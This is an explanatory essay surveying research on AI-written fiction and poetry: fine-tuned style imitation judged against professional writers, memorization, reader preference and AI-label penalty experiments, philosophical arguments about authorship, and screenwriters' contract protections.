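The instructions supplied the events, so the contest tested sentences and voice much more than invention. For Ottessa Moshfegh, the instructions described a narrator who buys a video recorder on September 11, 2001, loses a friend in the attacks and keeps rewatching footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower. The writer or the model had to turn this into 250 words that sounded like Moshfegh.

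Besides the 28 writers, the judges included 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In some trials, a judge read two unlabeled passages, one by a person and one by a machine, and chose the better written one. In others, the judge also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to its style and voice. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. They had to explain their choices, and the researchers excluded general readers who rushed or had AI write the explanations.

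The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, the only one of their three models that could be fine-tuned, for 30 of the authors, all living. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to reproduce the passages from their descriptions. They used 22 books for Haruki Murakami and two for Tony Tulathimutte. On average, the training text was 583 times as long as the prompt with its 20 samples. The researchers left the passage that the writers had imitated out of the training text. Each copy then wrote one passage, which the judges compared with all three human versions, making 90 pairs.

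### What the odds ratios mean

The researchers report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A reader who picks the machine's passage half the time has odds of 1 to 1. If the odds rise to 8 to 1, the odds ratio is 8, and the reader picks the machine's passage eight times out of nine, or about 89 percent of the time.

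This study uses the term differently. It divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, and each of these is the other turned upside down. If three quarters of the choices go to the machine, its odds are 3 to 1 and the human's are 1 to 3, so the ratio is 9. In general,

odds ratio = (share choosing AI ÷ share choosing human)².

The experts' ratio of 8.16 for style therefore means they chose the fine-tuned model's passage 74 percent of the time, not 89 percent. The table gives each ratio with how often the machine's passage was chosen.

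| Machine text | Judges | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | Experts | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| Prompting alone | General readers | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The experts clearly thought the fine-tuned models were better mimics. They preferred the models' passages on quality only modestly, with a margin of error that puts the preference between about 52 and 63 percent. But they mostly agreed on which passages were better. Their kappa on quality was 0.67, so two experts picked the same passage roughly 84 percent of the time. They saw some machine passages as plainly better than the human ones and others as plainly worse. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted each pair by majority vote, the human passage won 38 percent of the pairs.

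Two commercial programs that detect machine writing also missed nearly all the fine-tuned passages. Pangram flagged one of the 30 and GPTZero flagged none, although they flagged 97 and 91 percent of the prompted passages, respectively. The more likely Pangram rated a prompted passage to be machine-written, the less the experts liked it. This relationship was much weaker among general readers.

Training a model and having it write 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, and never more than $276. A writer would earn $25,000 for the same length at the rate the researchers paid, about 25 cents a word. The $81 covers only the raw text, not the labor of steering and editing it into a book.

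### Why the stock phrases went

In *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, a University of Michigan (2026) interview, Dhillon said the experts had disliked over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and unearned smoothness. The imitations of Junot Díaz, who mixes English, Spanish and slang, show how fine-tuning changed the writing. Prompted to imitate him, Google's Gemini wrote oddly poetic prose full of clichés. The fine-tuned model used his Spanish insults and his humor, and the experts preferred its imitation to the human one.

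Much of the stock phrasing probably comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reviews research on how this training reduces variety. One study it cites reports that people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer familiar text, and another traces the recurring names, settings and professions in machine stories to such ratings. A prompted assistant can still produce stock text even when the prompt includes 20 samples of Díaz's writing.

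Fine-tuning directly changes the probabilities a model assigns to the next word. Suppose a model has written "grief hit her like a" and gives "wave" a probability of 60 percent. If the author wrote "parking ticket", the training program raises the probability of "parking", and "wave" loses some of its share because the probabilities must add up to 1. Over thousands of passages, the model shifts toward the author's word choices and rhythms, without anyone having to define a cliché for it. Dhillon gives a similar explanation, that the model learns the author's habits instead of guessing at a voice from a short prompt.

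Fine-tuning may also work by undoing the assistant's habits, whichever author the model trains on. The researchers found almost no relation between how much an author had written and how well the model did. If the model had to learn each voice from scratch, more text should have helped. Dhillon attributed the weak imitation of Tulathimutte's style partly to the small number of books, which is hard to reconcile with that finding, although Tulathimutte could be an exception.

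Clichés were only part of what the experts objected to. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers removed the false positives. Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between a passage's detectability and the experts' dislike of it. Together with two other measures of style, it accounted for about a quarter. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for only 1.3 percent. The evidence supports the claim that fine-tuning removes stock phrasing, but the researchers did not measure most of what the experts had noticed in the prompted passages.

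### Thirty short passages

The fine-tuned results rest on 4,320 judgments of only 30 machine passages. The statistics account for each reader judging several pairs, but more readers cannot make up for having so few texts. Each model drew its words at random, like the network behind *Sunspring*, so a second passage might have done better or worse. The researchers report that the machine did better than the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. The result for each author comes from one machine passage and 72 judgments, 63 of them by general readers, so it is weak evidence of what the experts preferred.

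The machine passages also had some help. If a model left out part of the required content or copied the original passage, the researchers had it write another. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward constructions and any "logical inconsistency", a common weakness of machine fiction. The judges were therefore rating a fine-tuned model's work after editing. The human writers could revise for as long as they wished, which partly offsets this advantage, but nobody else corrected their work.

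The task suited the fine-tuned model, which was built to predict what a particular author would write next and had trained on that author's complete works, apart from the passage in question. Young writers also traditionally practice by imitation, and students have long copied George Saunders, one of the 50 authors in the experiment. But they do it to find their own voice, and the experiment did not require anyone to write in their own voice, so it cannot show whether a model could invent a style as distinctive as Saunders's.

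When American courts decide whether copying is fair use, they consider its effect on the market for the original work. In a suit by authors against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria had supposed that well-known authors with a distinctive style would lose few readers to machines, and the researchers think their results suggest otherwise. But they did not ask readers in the experiment to choose between a machine's imitation of Han Kang and her own writing, because the readers might have recognized the originals. The results show that the fine-tuned model was a better mimic than a talented young writer, but they don't show that Han Kang's readers would accept the substitute.

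The results contradict only half of Frey and Osborne's argument. A model trained on excellent prose did not write average prose, at least for 450 words. But the author's books had to exist first, as Frey had said about requests for text in the style of Shakespeare.

### Imitation or memory

The researchers checked whether a model trained on a novelist's books might please readers by reciting them. They compared each machine passage with the original on a scale of shared wording, where 1 means identical, and the scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.23. They also found little copying from the novelist's other pages.

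Chakrabarty and Ginsburg later helped show that the worry was reasonable. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and two other models on nearly the same task, expanding a plot summary into an author's full text. They then gave the models summaries from books held out of that training. By combining 100 attempts at every passage, they recovered up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, including single runs of more than 460 words. That total overstates how much the models memorized, because it counts any match of five words or more and most of the matched text came in runs of fewer than ten words, but the longest runs can't be explained by chance.

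The models had evidently learned these books in their original training. Fine-tuning on Murakami alone led them to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors, while fine-tuning on synthetic stories led them to reproduce very little. Liu and colleagues also found that a version of Meta's Llama model from before its assistant training reproduced a great deal of text, but the assistant version reproduced almost none until they fine-tuned it. So assistant training had hidden the learned text without erasing it, and may have done the same to the model's ability to write in a less generic style.

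The prose the experts preferred was therefore probably not copied, but some of its best phrases may derive from the author's sentences in ways that a check for matching words can't detect. Human imitators also borrow, but they seldom have a few million of the author's words to draw on.

### Replies and longer tests

The writer Ben Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, objected that nobody goes to a bookshop to buy a paragraph of Han Kang. He suspects that readers value clarity and simple rhetorical devices more in an isolated paragraph than in a chapter. He asked whether a model could, without human guidance, write even an ordinary detective story whose clues fit the solution. He mistakenly wrote that general readers had also preferred the human passages to the prompted ones, when they had preferred the machine's on quality. His main objection stands, and the researchers concede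 most of it. They wrote that the models of the time could not sustain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words, but that it was only a matter of time before models could.

They cite as independent support a *New York Times* quiz of March 2026, in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. But the quiz tested something closer to prompting than to fine-tuning. The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, quotes its explanation that the AI chose a strong piece of writing and made a version "using its own voice". The 54 percent is also close to the result for prompted models, which general readers chose 57 percent of the time on quality. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) adds that such short, isolated passages do not need sustained coherence, and guesses that longer ones would favor people for now.

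Some researchers have tried longer texts, though none repeated the original experiment at greater length. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models to write stories of about 1,500 words in the style of four target books. An automatic judge of style provided the reward, so the training rewarded resemblance to the author and not a good plot.

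*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) describes a test in which a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote scripts using a "skill library" trained on twenty novels. Five readers preferred the human script in 47 of 75 comparisons and Claude's in 21, with 7 ties. They preferred the human scripts more strongly when the library was empty. The test was small and two of the readers co-wrote the paper, but the only screenwriter among the five preferred Claude's script in 9 of 15 pairs.

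*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence that the problem with machine fiction is not only its prose style. The researchers had a model infer a premise from each of 10,272 published short stories, then had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write stories from those premises. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, then answered questions about every story's construction, such as how often it jumps in time and how openly it states its theme. Using only these answers, and none about style, a classifier separated human stories from machine ones with a score of 93.2 out of 100. Editing the machine stories to improve their style did not make them harder to tell from human ones. The machine stories explained their themes too much and kept to a single tidy plot, while the human stories left their main characters'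 choices more morally ambiguous.

Nobody had fine-tuned those five models on an author's books, so the result does not prove that a fine-tuned model would have the same faults. But the training method gives a reason to expect them. A model trained on separate passages of 250 to 650 words gets no examples of how an author moves from one chapter to another, much as Goodwin's networks got no examples of how a script moves from the first scene to the last. The descriptions also specified what should happen, so the model would have to learn plotting from something else.

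Readers may also judge prose differently once they have spent more time with it. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) describes an experiment in which avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from novels. Both versions had the original author's plot, so they differed mostly in their prose. In close reading, readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgments. When reading for pleasure, 19 of 30 readers preferred it, too few to rule out chance. The AI had no special training on the author, so the experiment tests the effect of length rather than fine-tuning.

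Dhillon said in January 2026 that his group was already studying long-form prose. He expected the imitation of voice to carry over to longer work, but thought that sustaining plot, character and pacing over tens of thousands of words would be much harder without a person revising each scene. The fine-tuned model in the experiment dates from 2024, and the strongest current models are far more capable, so the long-form study will be better evidence of lasting limits if it includes them.

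### What the writers made of it

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. Each had received ten pairs in which a judge had preferred the machine's passage to theirs, and five in which they themselves had preferred the machine's passage to a colleague's. One was "pretty horrified" to have chosen the machine's text. Another worried about having judged mainly on readability and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. If other experts did the same, the blind choices understate how much they value originality. However, people who have just learned that they preferred a machine's writing have a motive to revise their standards.

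Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that many of the writers then valued writing less for the quality of the finished text and more for the process and intention behind it. They gave up the claim that people write better, at least at this length, and claimed instead that it matters who wrote the words. All the judges chose without knowing who wrote each text, so the experiment cannot show whether book buyers would agree with the writers.

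## What ordinary readers prefer, and what the AI label does

In blind tests, readers without literary training often choose machine text over human writing, even when it comes from a prompt alone. But such readers tend to rate a text lower when told that a machine wrote it.

### The poetry experiments

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published the best-known test with ordinary readers in *Scientific Reports* in November 2024. They chose five fairly short poems, avoiding very famous ones, by each of ten English-language poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, the 17th-century satirist Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, Eliot, Ginsberg, Plath and Dorothea Lasky, the only one still living. According to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who critiqued the study in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), they then asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, for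 short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five, regardless of quality.

In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one named poet and five ChatGPT imitations, and judged which were which. They were correct about 46 percent of the time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*. In the second, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Those given no information about who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher on average than the human poets'.

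Readers in the first experiment made 16,340 judgments and got 46 percent right. With that many judgments, random guessing would seldom score more than a point away from 50 percent, so the result suggests that readers noticed a real difference between the two kinds of poem but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The mistake need not have been common. If readers relied on a cue that always misled them in 8 percent of the judgments and guessed at random in the rest, the score would be 46 percent.

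The difficulty of the human poems probably misled readers. When they explained their answers, they wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about ChatGPT's. The poem they most often took for a machine's was Eliot's satire "The Boston Evening Transcript". One participant complained that it made no sense and could not have come from someone with feelings. According to Scimex's *Shakespeare or ChatGPT?*, the five poems that readers thought least likely to be human were all by real poets. People evidently expected a machine to write nonsense. That expectation would have suited the network behind *Sunspring*, but GPT-3.5 wrote clear and fluent verse.

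ChatGPT's copying may also have misled a few readers. One of its Chaucer poems is the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing, one Byron imitation begins with "She walks in beauty like the night", and one Dickinson imitation starts with one of her stanzas. Readers who recognized these lines had good reason to answer "human". But these were only three of the 100 poems, and even if every reader got them wrong, the score would fall by only about 1.5 points.

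Davis pointed out that better cues were available. Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems have four-line stanzas that rhyme in pairs or alternately. He proposed calling a poem machine-made if it fits that pattern or is a single couplet or a Shakespearean sonnet. This rule correctly classifies about 88 percent of the human poems and about the same share of the machine poems. He devised it after looking at the poems, which inflates its accuracy on them, but it also correctly classified as human 85 percent of the 702 poems in a printed anthology. He expects readers would have scored very well if they had first seen five examples of each kind.

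The poems were easy to tell apart for someone who knew the signs, but the participants did not know them. About 90 percent of them read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds did not know their assigned poet at all. The more experienced readers did no better, perhaps because reading poets such as Dickinson does not teach people to recognize ChatGPT's style.

### Why readers liked the simpler poems

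Porter and Machery think that readers preferred the AI poems largely because those poems were easier to understand. A poem by Eliot or Plath may reward study, but a reader with little time gets a mood or theme more reliably from an AI poem. ChatGPT's imitation of Plath opens with air that is "thick with tension" and a mind that is "a tangled mess", so the speaker's unhappiness is obvious. The same account explains the first experiment. Readers expected to like human poems better, so when they enjoyed a clear one, they took that as a sign that a person had written it.

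Davis accepts this explanation, though he found no original thought, metaphor or phrase in the machine's fifty poems, except perhaps a simple tale about a greedy merchant. He doubts the result would hold with different poets. Most of the ten did not write for a mass audience, and he suggests that readers might have liked Longfellow, Kipling or Dorothy Parker more.

He also recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929. Richards gave students poems without their authors' names, and many praised sentimental verse and dismissed Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins. Untrained readers therefore preferred easy poems to difficult ones long before computers wrote poetry. The 2024 result is better evidence that a program can now write easy poems than that it can compete with Whitman. That may still matter a good deal commercially, since most people who buy books are not literary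 critics.

### Newer tests of fiction

Readers have since shown a similar preference in prose. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog, some by award-winning authors and some by AI, and asked visitors to rate each one and guess its origin. They could not reliably tell which stories were AI-written, and they liked the AI stories better, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Visitors to a fantasy novelist's blog presumably read more fantasy than most people, so unfamiliarity with the genre is a less likely explanation than it was for the poems. But they chose to take part, and eight stories is a small sample.

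A larger experiment followed in August 2026. CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) links it to the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University and the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the 1,682 participants found the AI's stories better and more engaging, especially when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. Mehrotra's *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (2026) adds that this advantage disappeared once readers learned that an AI had written them.

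General readers' preference for AI prose is real but weaker than headlines suggest. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, they chose the prompted models' prose 50 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the model. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.08, so two of them picked the same passage about 55 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for two experts. A 57 percent majority among people who agree this little is a slight tilt in the average of very different tastes, and it does not mean that the typical reader finds machine prose better.

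Length may also matter. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"*, avid readers mostly preferred human translations of long excerpts, though they could not reliably identify the machine translations. Some praised the human version for "having soul", the quality the Prague actors had found lacking in their script, but these readers were judging from the prose alone.

Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* calls the *New York Times* quiz of March 2026 "a deeply defective experiment" whose results people have wildly overinterpreted. He still thinks everyone would probably agree that most people struggle to identify well-prompted AI writing and probably think it reads better. This seems a fair summary of the evidence on short passages.

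### Changing only the label

Comparing a human text with a machine text cannot separate the effect of the author's name from the effect of the words, because both differ. *The human-authorship halo* separates these effects using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which describes a trivial argument on a bus in 99 styles. Two Princeton researchers took 30 of these versions in English translation and asked GPT-4 to rewrite the plainest version in each style, for example as science fiction. Each of 556 people saw five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the style.

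One group saw no names, another saw the correct names, and a third saw the names swapped, with GPT-4's passage labeled as Queneau's and his as GPT-4's. Thirteen language models judged the same pairs. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

| Names shown | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

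Human readers chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped. The midpoint, 54.7%, is almost exactly the share that chose it without labels. So GPT-4's text gave it an advantage of about 5 points over an even split, and the human label added about 7 points to whichever passage carried it. Correct labels therefore turned GPT-4's slight lead into a slight human lead, too small to distinguish from a tie.

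For the AI judges, the label made a difference of about 17 points. Other studies have found that AI judges often favor machine writing when it is unlabeled, but these judges turned sharply against it when it was labeled as AI. The researchers suggest that the models learned this bias from people during training.

Because Queneau is famous, some readers may have deferred to his reputation rather than simply preferring a human author. The researchers repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found much the same bias, but only among the AI judges. The task was also narrow, since readers judged which passage fitted a style, not which they would rather read.

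### The disclosure penalty

The largest set of label experiments avoids the problem of the famous name. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. The researchers published their plans before collecting the data. They gave people a poem or a short piece of prose and varied who they said had written it. The supposed human author was "a poet" in the first experiment and a participant in an earlier study in nearly all the others.

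People rated the same words an average of 6.2 percent lower if they believed that an AI had written them, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. At that rate, a story that would have earned 5 points out of 7 gets about 4.7. The drop is small for one reader, but it could determine which of two closely rated books ranks higher.

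The researchers then tried to find out when the penalty would shrink. Their *Online Appendix* describes these attempts, most of which failed.

| What they varied | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|
| First or third person | larger for first-person poems on one measure, with no clear pattern in later prose |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the repeat |
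| Judging the piece as art or for objective quality | none |
| Reading first about the impressive abilities of AI | none |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | larger in one experiment, no change in two repeats |
| Saying that a person wrote it with AI's help | about as large as for AI alone |

With so many variations, a few would seem to matter by chance, so the researchers were right to repeat the promising ones before believing them. They also found no consistent difference by age, gender or familiarity with AI.

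The last experiment reversed the deception by telling some of its 1,572 readers that an AI had written five human stories, which had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Even these winning stories lost 0.393 points for appeal when labeled as AI-written, and 0.390 when the label described a person working with an AI. Readers in these experiments penalized assistance about as heavily as full automation, which is awkward for the many writers who use AI for small parts of a text. However, the label did not specify how much help the writer had received, and readers may have imagined a lot.

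Whenever the researchers asked how authentic a piece seemed, readers rated the AI-labeled version lower, and the penalty disappeared once the analysis controlled for those ratings. Raj and colleagues therefore think perceived authenticity is the main reason for the penalty. This is plausible, but the same people gave both ratings in one sitting, so someone who disliked the idea of an AI author could have marked the piece down on every scale, including authenticity.

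Ratings also don't measure willingness to pay. In one experiment, participants could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece by the same kind of author, and the label made no significant difference to how many did. Ten cents is a poor proxy for the price of a novel, and the AI label didn't clearly lower appeal ratings in that experiment unless the researchers had humanized the AI. But it was their only test involving money, and it doesn't support the idea that readers will pay more for human work.

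### A study that found no clear penalty

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words. They showed each of 300 people one story, credited to an invented American writer, credited to Claude, or with no author line. They excluded people who had forgotten the label or misunderstood the story, which left 254. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author line. None of the differences was statistically significant, and nobody had predicted that stories with no author line would rate lowest.

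Their result is consistent with the larger series. Claude's stories scored about 4 percent lower than the supposedly human ones, not far from the series average of 6.2 percent. With about 80 readers per label, chance could easily shift that gap by 0.4 points in either direction, while a 6.2 percent penalty would be only about 0.3 points. Todasco and Cesare concede their experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size. It is good evidence against a large penalty but only weak evidence about a small one.

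The label did strongly affect how much work readers imagined. They estimated that the story took about 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human and about 6 when it was labeled as Claude's. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more, even among those who thought Claude had written it. This fits the effort heuristic, the habit of judging quality by apparent labor, though people may also assume that a story they enjoyed took longer.

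People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story credited to Claude than one credited to a person, but those with a high opinion showed no such difference. An average penalty near zero can therefore hide readers who care a great deal. Afterwards, 43 of the 300 participants could not say who the author was supposed to be, although all but one of them had understood the story. If people forget an author line within five minutes, a small notice on a book's copyright page may have little effect.

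### What the name adds

Some of the penalty is a mistake about the text. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, readers who believed that an AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of 14 qualities, whoever had really written them. The 14 qualities included rhythm and sound, so the label must have lowered the ratings for at least one of these, although both depend on a poem's words and not on its author.

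Other judgments can reasonably depend on the author. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren sold forged Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s, and when he confessed in 1945, the paintings lost their standing although they had not changed. The philosopher Denis Dutton argued that a work of art is partly a performance, so its audience admires the achievement as well as the object. A fast piano recording, for example, is much less interesting if an engineer sped it up. On this view, a reader who thinks less of a poem after learning that it took six seconds to produce has learned something relevant, and calling that reader biased assumes that only the words matter.

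People disagree about whether it matters who wrote a work. The Londoners who complained about *The Last Screenwriter* objected to its author. Lasky, whose own poems were in the poetry experiment, told the *Washington Post* that if people enjoyed a machine's poem more, she did not care who wrote it. Neither view rests on a mistake about quality, so better blind tests will not settle the disagreement. But the value of human authorship depends on readers being able to find out who the author is, and in these experiments they could rarely tell from the text.

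### Chiang's argument from choices

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has made the most widely discussed case that art needs a human maker. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, an essay in *The New Yorker*, Chiang (2024) calls art "something that results from making a lot of choices" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest.

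He argues that it can do so by averaging the choices of other writers, which makes the prose bland, or by imitating one of them, which makes it derivative. He also argues that a language model does not intend to communicate anything. When a friend says "I'm happy to see you", the words matter because the friend is happy, even if the phrase is common, whereas a chatbot that produces the same words feels nothing.

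The best reply to the argument from choices is that people can make choices after writing the prompt as well as in it. Chiang discusses the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to arrive at the 20 he exhibited, and accepts that such a user may be an artist. He also allows, in a passage quoted in *A.I. and Art*, that someone who typed a hundred thousand words of prompts to get a novel might deserve to be called its author. He doubts that AI companies want to sell a program that takes as much effort as writing the book. He may be right about the companies, but his conclusion then depends on how people use the software, not on what the software is.

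The number of choices an artist makes is also a poor guide to the quality of the result. Duchamp made very few for *Fountain*. The fine-tuned models generated nearly all the words in their passages, yet trained writers preferred these to passages by people who had made every choice themselves. Chiang can fairly answer that the models' passages were imitations, as he had predicted. But they were not bland, so his account of where blandness comes from does not show that it is unavoidable. Oliver (2024) makes a related objection in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreeing that AI writes poor poetry but arguing that the reason is still a mystery, while Chiang treats the technology itself as the obstacle.

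Chiang's argument works better as an account of credit. If someone types a hundred words and receives a story, even readers who love the story have good reason not to praise that person as they would praise a writer. The experiments don't test his point about intention, because readers can't check for an intention by rating the prose. Jefferson made the same point in 1949 when he demanded a sonnet that came from felt emotion.

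### Kelly's argument from social standing

Sean Dorrance Kelly, a philosopher at Harvard, argued in a 2019 essay for *MIT Technology Review* that the obstacle lies in the community around the artist. In his view, the highest creative achievements change people's idea of what is worth doing, and they can do so only if people accept the maker as someone entitled to change it. His example was Schoenberg, whom Boden had also used. Many people could devise a new way to arrange notes, but Kelly wrote that Schoenberg counts as a great innovator because listeners could see in his music a vision of how the world should be.

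If a program had printed Schoenberg's score in Vienna in 1910, listeners would have had good reason to think the machine was faulty. They could take Schoenberg seriously because he shared their musical tradition and had something at stake in rejecting part of it. Similarly, the *Sunspring* audience enjoyed the line about a man standing in the stars, but nobody concluded that screenwriting should change. Blind tests can't refute Kelly's argument, because it doesn't require the machine's work to be worse.

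The strongest reply is that people grant this standing and can extend it to machines. Professional Go players have studied and adopted moves from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, including some that experts had thought were errors. A machine changed their idea of good play without being a member of their community. But players could check that the moves won, because Go has a score. Listeners can't check a new kind of music this way, so they would have to trust the composer for longer before they understood it.

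Kelly could also say that people shouldn't grant machines this authority, and he did warn that treating machine creativity as a substitute for our own would make us forget why creativity matters to human life. But that replaces a claim about what machines can't do with advice that audiences may ignore. The argument also protects fewer people than it seems to. Boden thought that nearly all professional artists explore existing styles, and a competent detective novelist doesn't need the authority to change what counts as a novel.

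### How screenwriters' contracts protect credit

Hollywood's writers have protected human authorship through a union contract, without having to win the arguments over what readers prefer or what the AI label does. Members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, then approved a contract with the major studios with 99 percent of the vote. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the contract included guidelines on the use of AI.

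Under these rules, an AI system can't be a writer, and text it generates doesn't count as literary material or source material, the categories that determine pay and credit. If a studio hires someone to fix a screenplay drafted by a chatbot, it must disclose where the draft came from. It must also treat the writer as working from scratch rather than rewriting another author's script, which would pay less and could mean sharing the credit. A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it.

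Under these rules, a studio owes the human writer the same minimum fee and the same claim to credit whether the machine-written script is brilliant or terrible. This removes much of the reason to start with a machine's draft, and the protection would not end when machines improved, as one based on quality would. But the rules bind only companies that have signed the contract, so Luisi, who made his film independently in Switzerland, could leave the writing to ChatGPT.

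In April 2026, the guild's members voted 4,282 to 456 to ratify a successor to their 2023 contract, which runs until May 2030 (Writers Guild of America East, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP*, 2026). According to the union's summary (WGA, 2026), the new contract keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one about training. A company that licenses writers' scripts, or the films and shows based on them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for the writers. The summary includes no fixed price or right to refuse.

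## Whether machine writing is original or all alike

Someone who reads one machine-written story can't tell whether the same program would give the next hundred people nearly the same story. Most of the experiments with judges and readers compared single texts, so they couldn't measure this similarity. Other researchers have compared a model's texts with each other, with other models' texts, and with what people write for the same task.

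### Better stories that are more alike

The best-known experiment of this kind had people write with a machine's help instead of competing against it. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. About a third of the writers worked alone, another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. The writers could not copy and paste the ideas, and GPT-4 received the same short prompt every time.

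Another 600 people, also ordinary readers, each rated about six stories on nine-point scales, without knowing that some writers had received ideas from AI. The novelty score combined ratings of how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness score covered whether the story suited its audience, could grow into a book and might find a publisher. Before starting their stories, the writers took a short creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible.

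| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, all writers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Novelty, writers with low test scores | +6.3% | +10.7% |
| Usefulness, writers with low test scores | +5.5% | +11.5% |

Writers with high test scores gained almost nothing from AI, because readers liked their stories with or without it. Those with low scores caught up when they had access to five AI ideas, and readers rated their stories up to 26.6 percent better written. The gains were modest in absolute terms, with the 8.1 percent rise in novelty amounting to about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. The AI ideas did not make the stories funnier, and writers noticed no difference when they rated their own work.

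To find out whether the stories had become more alike, Doshi and Hauser used text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of list A × length of list B),

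where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0.

Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of all the other stories in its group and multiplied the result by 100. Access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to that average, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. The scores of stories that people wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the shift was roughly a tenth of that range. It was fairly clear that this happened because writers who could ask GPT-4 stayed close to what it suggested. Their stories were about 5 percent more similar to its ideas than the other stories were.

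Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI, but readers get a narrower range of stories if everyone does so. Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as essays by GPT-4. Axios' *Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which people invented a toy that used a brick and a fan, and 94 percent of the ideas from those who used ChatGPT overlapped with others.

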